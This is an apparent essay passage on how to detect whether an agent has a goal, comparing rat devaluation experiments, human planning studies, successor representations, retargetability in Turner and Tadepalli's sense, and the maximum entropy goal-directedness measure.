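Adams and Dickinson discussed the result as evidence on whether the food itself is part of what a rat learns when it learns to press. The result does not show that the rats planned ahead.

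### When practice turns into habit

Learning theories predict that long practice makes behaviour less sensitive to devaluation. *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) cites animal experiments that support this, including later work by Adams. But the number of training sessions alone is a poor predictor of how sensitive behaviour will be.

Iguchi and colleagues (2017), in *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, trained three groups of ten or eleven rats for 2, 8 or 16 days. They then let the rats eat either the food they had worked for or ordinary chow for an hour, and measured their pressing while no food was delivered. The rats trained for 8 days pressed less after filling up on the food they had worked for, but those trained for 2 or 16 days did not.

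Other experiments differ widely on when this change happens. In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, the lever appeared at the start of each trial, and rats that were sensitive after one session became insensitive within six. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats pressed for alcohol, and after at least 100 sessions they still pressed less if they had just had some. A few became more sensitive with practice.

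Habits from overtraining are even harder to produce in people. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* reports five failed attempts, including two attempts to repeat the one experiment that had seemed to work. In that experiment, people pressed keys for snacks, then ate one snack until they were tired of it. Afterwards, those with one day of practice pressed less for that snack, while those with three days kept pressing for it.

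Vázquez-Millán and colleagues suspected that some people in such experiments keep pressing because they still want the snack, perhaps to eat later, so they replaced the snacks with money and made one of the two outcomes a loss. Among 107 students, three days of training produced no more habit-like pressing than one day. Most participants adjusted, and those who did not were more likely to have misunderstood the new instructions.

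An experimenter could make the same mistake with a game agent, concluding that it has only habits when it hasn't learned the new reward. DreamerV2 failed the LoCA test partly because old data kept it from learning the new reward. Experimenters should check that an agent has learned the reward before drawing that conclusion.

The time available for a decision also matters. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues describe experiments in which the same people fell back on old responses when they had to react quickly but responded to the new values when they had more time. For a similar reason, a network-guided search could look habitual with 50 simulations and goal-directed with 50,000.

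### People who plan only partly

In *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (2011), Daw, Gershman and colleagues designed a task that measures how far people rely on each kind of learning. On each of 201 trials, 17 participants first chose between two options. One option led to symbol pair X 70% of the time and to pair Y otherwise, and the other option had these probabilities reversed. They then chose one symbol from the pair and sometimes won money. Each symbol's chance of winning drifted slowly.

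Suppose a participant takes the option that usually leads to X, arrives at Y instead, and wins. A model-free learner becomes more likely to repeat that choice because it ended in a win, but a learner with a model of the task becomes more likely to switch. If the win raises the estimated value of Y by 10 points, the option that usually leads to Y gains 7 points and the one just chosen gains 3.

The participants' choices showed both effects. Daw and colleagues fitted a weighted average of the two kinds of value,

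Q = w × Q(model-based) + (1 − w) × Q(model-free),

and the median w was 0.39. Brain scans showed a similar mixture in the ventral striatum, a region that researchers had associated with model-free learning alone. Daw and colleagues took this as evidence against a separate model-free learner in the brain. If people's choices can depend on both at once, a game agent that adapts halfway need not have a goal in some positions and habits in the rest.

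Momennejad, Russek and colleagues (2017), in *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*, examined a method between the two. The successor representation is a form of the successor features described earlier, with one feature for each state. It therefore adjusts to new rewards at once but still encodes the old routes.

For example, path A might lead through room 1 to a prize of 10, and path B through room 2 to a prize of 1. The player learns to take path A. The experimenter then makes a change and shows it to the player in the later rooms, without letting the player start from either path again.

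| Change | Model-free agent | Agent with successor representation | Agent that plans with a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two prizes swap places | keeps to A | switches to B | switches to B |
| The exits of rooms 1 and 2 swap | keeps to A | keeps to A | switches to B |

People show some of the middle pattern. According to *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction*, participants in experiments by Momennejad and colleagues had difficulty when the routes changed or when a change in reward required a new choice later on. The paper quotes the researchers' description of this as a "subtler, more cognitive notion of habit".

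A planner that learns about rewards faster than about routes might adapt better to new rewards than to new routes without using a successor representation. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts*, which uses both kinds of change with 130 low-risk drinkers, also simulates a planner that learns about rewards three times as fast as about routes.

The table implies that if a game agent needs little retraining when only its objective changes, this is evidence that its goal is separable, but not that it plans. To test whether it plans, an experimenter would have to change the rules as well.

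### Is having a goal the same as planning?

*Goal-directed = Model-based RL?* suggests that Shah's idea of goal-directed behaviour may be close to what reinforcement learning researchers call model-based. This would explain why the minimax player adapts to a reversed objective and the lookup table doesn't. It also fits the behaviour of the rats, which pressed less when the result of pressing lost its value.

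In the comments, the critic who called AlphaZero without its search "fairly goal-directed" said the same of OpenAI Five and AlphaStar, which play the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II. Another example was a program that solves mazes by keeping its right hand on the wall, which works in any maze whose walls all connect to the outside. The commenter who proposed it said the program seemed somewhat goal-directed even though it requires no model. The essay's author answered that an agent that had learned such a rule had presumably inferred it from a model of what mazes are like.

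The maze program is also a problem for retargeting cost. If someone moves the exit, the program still finds it without any changes. But it makes the moves it would have made anyway and only stops in a different place, so the third step of the argument fails. If the new objective is to leave by the shortest route, someone has to write a different program.

Experiments also show that planning is neither necessary nor sufficient for easy retargeting. PlaNet plans with a learned model but failed the LoCA test, whereas agents with successor features can respond to new rewards without looking ahead. The Sokoban agents plan, but nobody has given them a new kind of target. An agent can adapt quickly if it stores the value of outcomes separately from its knowledge of how to reach them and combines the two, through planning or another method, when it chooses a move.

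An agent can also have a goal and be bad at reaching it. AlphaGo, DeepMind's earlier Go program, would consistently lose to AlphaZero, but *Focus* argues that AlphaGo would still be playing to win. *Focus* therefore compares an agent's policy with the policies that reinforcement learning produces at all stages of training for a goal, not just the best one. The normalised score S similarly allows for weak play by comparing a weak agent with a reference agent of the same kind.

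### Thermostats, false readings and tangled networks

Turning a thermostat's dial changes its target immediately, but few people would say a thermostat has goals in any interesting sense. One answer is that the dial does represent a goal, but very little behaviour depends on it. A table that says whether to heat at each tenth of a degree from 10 to 30 °C has about 200 entries, and raising the target from 20 to 22 °C means correcting 20 of them. In Nim with three heaps, changing one line in a search program replaces at least 36 such corrections. The number of corrections a change replaces is a better guide to how much behaviour depends on the goal than the size of the change alone.

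The thermostat raises another problem. It heats whenever

target − reading > 0,

so raising the target by 2 degrees has the same effect as making the sensor read 2 degrees too low. Raising the target changes the goal, while the false reading leaves the goal alone and misrepresents the room. Moving the cheese in a maze likewise sends an agent somewhere new without changing what it heads for.

The edit to channel 55 in the maze network is hard to classify for this reason. It may have set a new destination, or it may have made the network respond as if the cheese were somewhere else. The second reading seems more likely, because the channel normally tracks the cheese. To distinguish the two, an engineer could check whether the agent uses the same information for anything else. For example, if a frost alarm shares the thermostat's sensor, a false reading affects the alarm but a new target temperature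 doesn't. If an agent uses the information for only one purpose, it may be impossible to tell the two descriptions apart by experimenting on its behaviour.

A goal may also be present but inseparable from an agent's skills. An ordinary Q-network, like a value network that outputs a single number, combines the worth of an outcome with its predicted frequency, so an engineer cannot edit one without changing the other. It's fair to reply that such an agent has no separable goal, and that the argument is only about detecting separable goals.

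But how tangled a goal looks can depend on whether the engineer counts the numbers changed or the directions changed. Suppose a network passes 128 numbers from one linear step to the next, and one of them represents the goal. Someone could multiply these numbers by an invertible matrix and have the next step reverse the multiplication. The agent would play exactly as before, but changing its goal could now require altering all 128 numbers. Adding a single steering vector could still change the goal if the engineer knew the right direction. Needing a large edit is therefore weak evidence that the agent doesn't represent a goal.

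### Whose objective, and where the agent ends

Retargeting cost concerns what the objective does while the program runs, whoever put it there. One might object that a search program's goal belongs to the programmer who wrote the line that scores finished games, but that objection is about where the goal came from. In the discussion under *Focus*, the essay's author distinguishes systems that direct themselves, as an optimizer does, from systems with a hardcoded direction. By that distinction, a search program directs itself even though a person chose its objective, while a lookup table does not.

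The objection is stronger if it concerns the evidence. Anyone who has read a search program's source code already knows where its objective is, and learns nothing more about its location by finding that the program needs little retraining when the objective changes. The measurement is still worth making, because a method for detecting goals should at least succeed where the answer is known.

The result also depends on what counts as part of the agent. A frozen model-free network does not respond to a new reward at all. If the agent includes the training program, it is easy to redirect, since a programmer can change one line of the reward code and retrain the network. A commenter on *Focus* also counts the human researchers who run the training as part of the agent. The test measures something different under each definition. The rats' test, for instance, allowed new learning about the food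 but no practice with the lever. An experimenter who reports that an agent needed little retraining should state which kinds of learning the test allowed.

### Retargetability as a property of training

Turner and Tadepalli, in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, include the training process. They define retargetability for any procedure that turns parameters θ, such as a reward function, into probabilities of outcomes. Let f(A | θ) be the probability of an outcome in the set A. The procedure is retargetable from A to B if there is a fixed rearrangement φ of the parameters such that, for every θ,

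if f(A | θ) > f(B | θ), then f(A | φθ) < f(B | φθ).

In the Pac-Man example, A contains only death by a ghost, and B contains a cherry and an apple. If death is worth 10, the cherry 5 and the apple 0, a procedure that picks the most valuable outcome picks death. Swapping the values of death and the cherry makes it pick the cherry. Reversing a board game's objective rearranges values in the same way, by swapping the scores for winning and losing.

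This definition does not measure computation or skill. A procedure that picks one of the three outcomes at random trivially qualifies because it never favours death over fruit, but one that always picks death does not.

In harder games, whether an agent can be redirected depends partly on its skill. Turner and Tadepalli give the example of Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which rewards are rare. The original DQN never learns to leave the first room, so rewarding it for collecting items elsewhere cannot redirect it there. They think Go-Explore, which explores much better, is far more retargetable, and they expect the same of sufficiently powerful planning algorithms.

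A training process can be highly retargetable even if every network it produces is a fixed set of reflexes, so retargetability doesn't show whether any of those networks represents a goal. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that highly capable trained agents may pursue internal goals, and that different rewards would produce different goals, but they don't prove this.

### Goal-directedness computed from behaviour

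MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that it is reasonable to attribute a goal to a system when doing so helps to predict its behaviour. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), compares two predictions of an agent's actions. One assumes that the agent acts at random. The other assumes that it pursues a given objective with some level of skill, and is otherwise as random as possible. For a game in which the agent observes the full state, the measure is

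MEG = max over β of E[ Σ (log π_β(a | s) − log(1/k)) ],

where k is the number of available actions, π_β is the predicted policy, and β sets how strongly that policy favours better actions. The average is over the states and actions that occur when the agent plays.

In the first example, a mouse can go left or right, with cheese on one side. If it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction has an average log probability of −0.50. Random guessing has −0.69, and MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions.

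MacDermott and colleagues also tested MEG in a small gridworld with a cliff. It fell towards 0 as they made the agent's moves more random. It also fell when they enlarged the target area from one square to four, because more policies do well on an easier objective, so success is weaker evidence that the agent is aiming for it.

MEG depends on a policy and its environment, not on how the agent computes its moves. The minimax player and the lookup table make identical moves, so they have identical MEG. MEG is also the same for an objective and its reverse, because β can be negative. A mouse that always avoids the cheese therefore also scores 0.69. If every score in a game against a fixed opponent changes sign, the old agent has the same MEG for the new objective as for the old one, although it loses every game it used to win. MacDermott and colleagues mention a signed version, which is negative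 for an agent that does worse than random.

The table compares the conclusions that the three approaches would support about agents that play equally well before the objective changes. "Frozen" means that the network's weights stay unchanged.

| Agent | Retargeting cost | Retargetability in Turner and Tadepalli's sense | MEG for the old objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure tree search to the end of the game | one changed line, so the objective is separable | yes, through the scores of finished games | high |
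| Search guided by a frozen network | anything from a little extra search to an impractical amount, so the objective is only partly separable | only if the search can overcome the old priors and values | high |
| Frozen model-free network | requires an edit or retraining, so the answer depends on what that takes | no, unless the network takes the goal as an input | high |
| Model-free network with its training program | one changed line, then training | yes, if training explores enough | high |

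MEG could distinguish more of these agents if an experimenter changed the objective and then computed MEG's signed version for the new objective before any retraining. The minimax player would have a positive score and the lookup table a negative one. MacDermott and colleagues suggest using interventions in a related way, to separate true goals from ones that happen to predict behaviour in familiar conditions. They also plan to apply MEG to a neural network's hidden states, so that the measurement would use more than the agent's moves.
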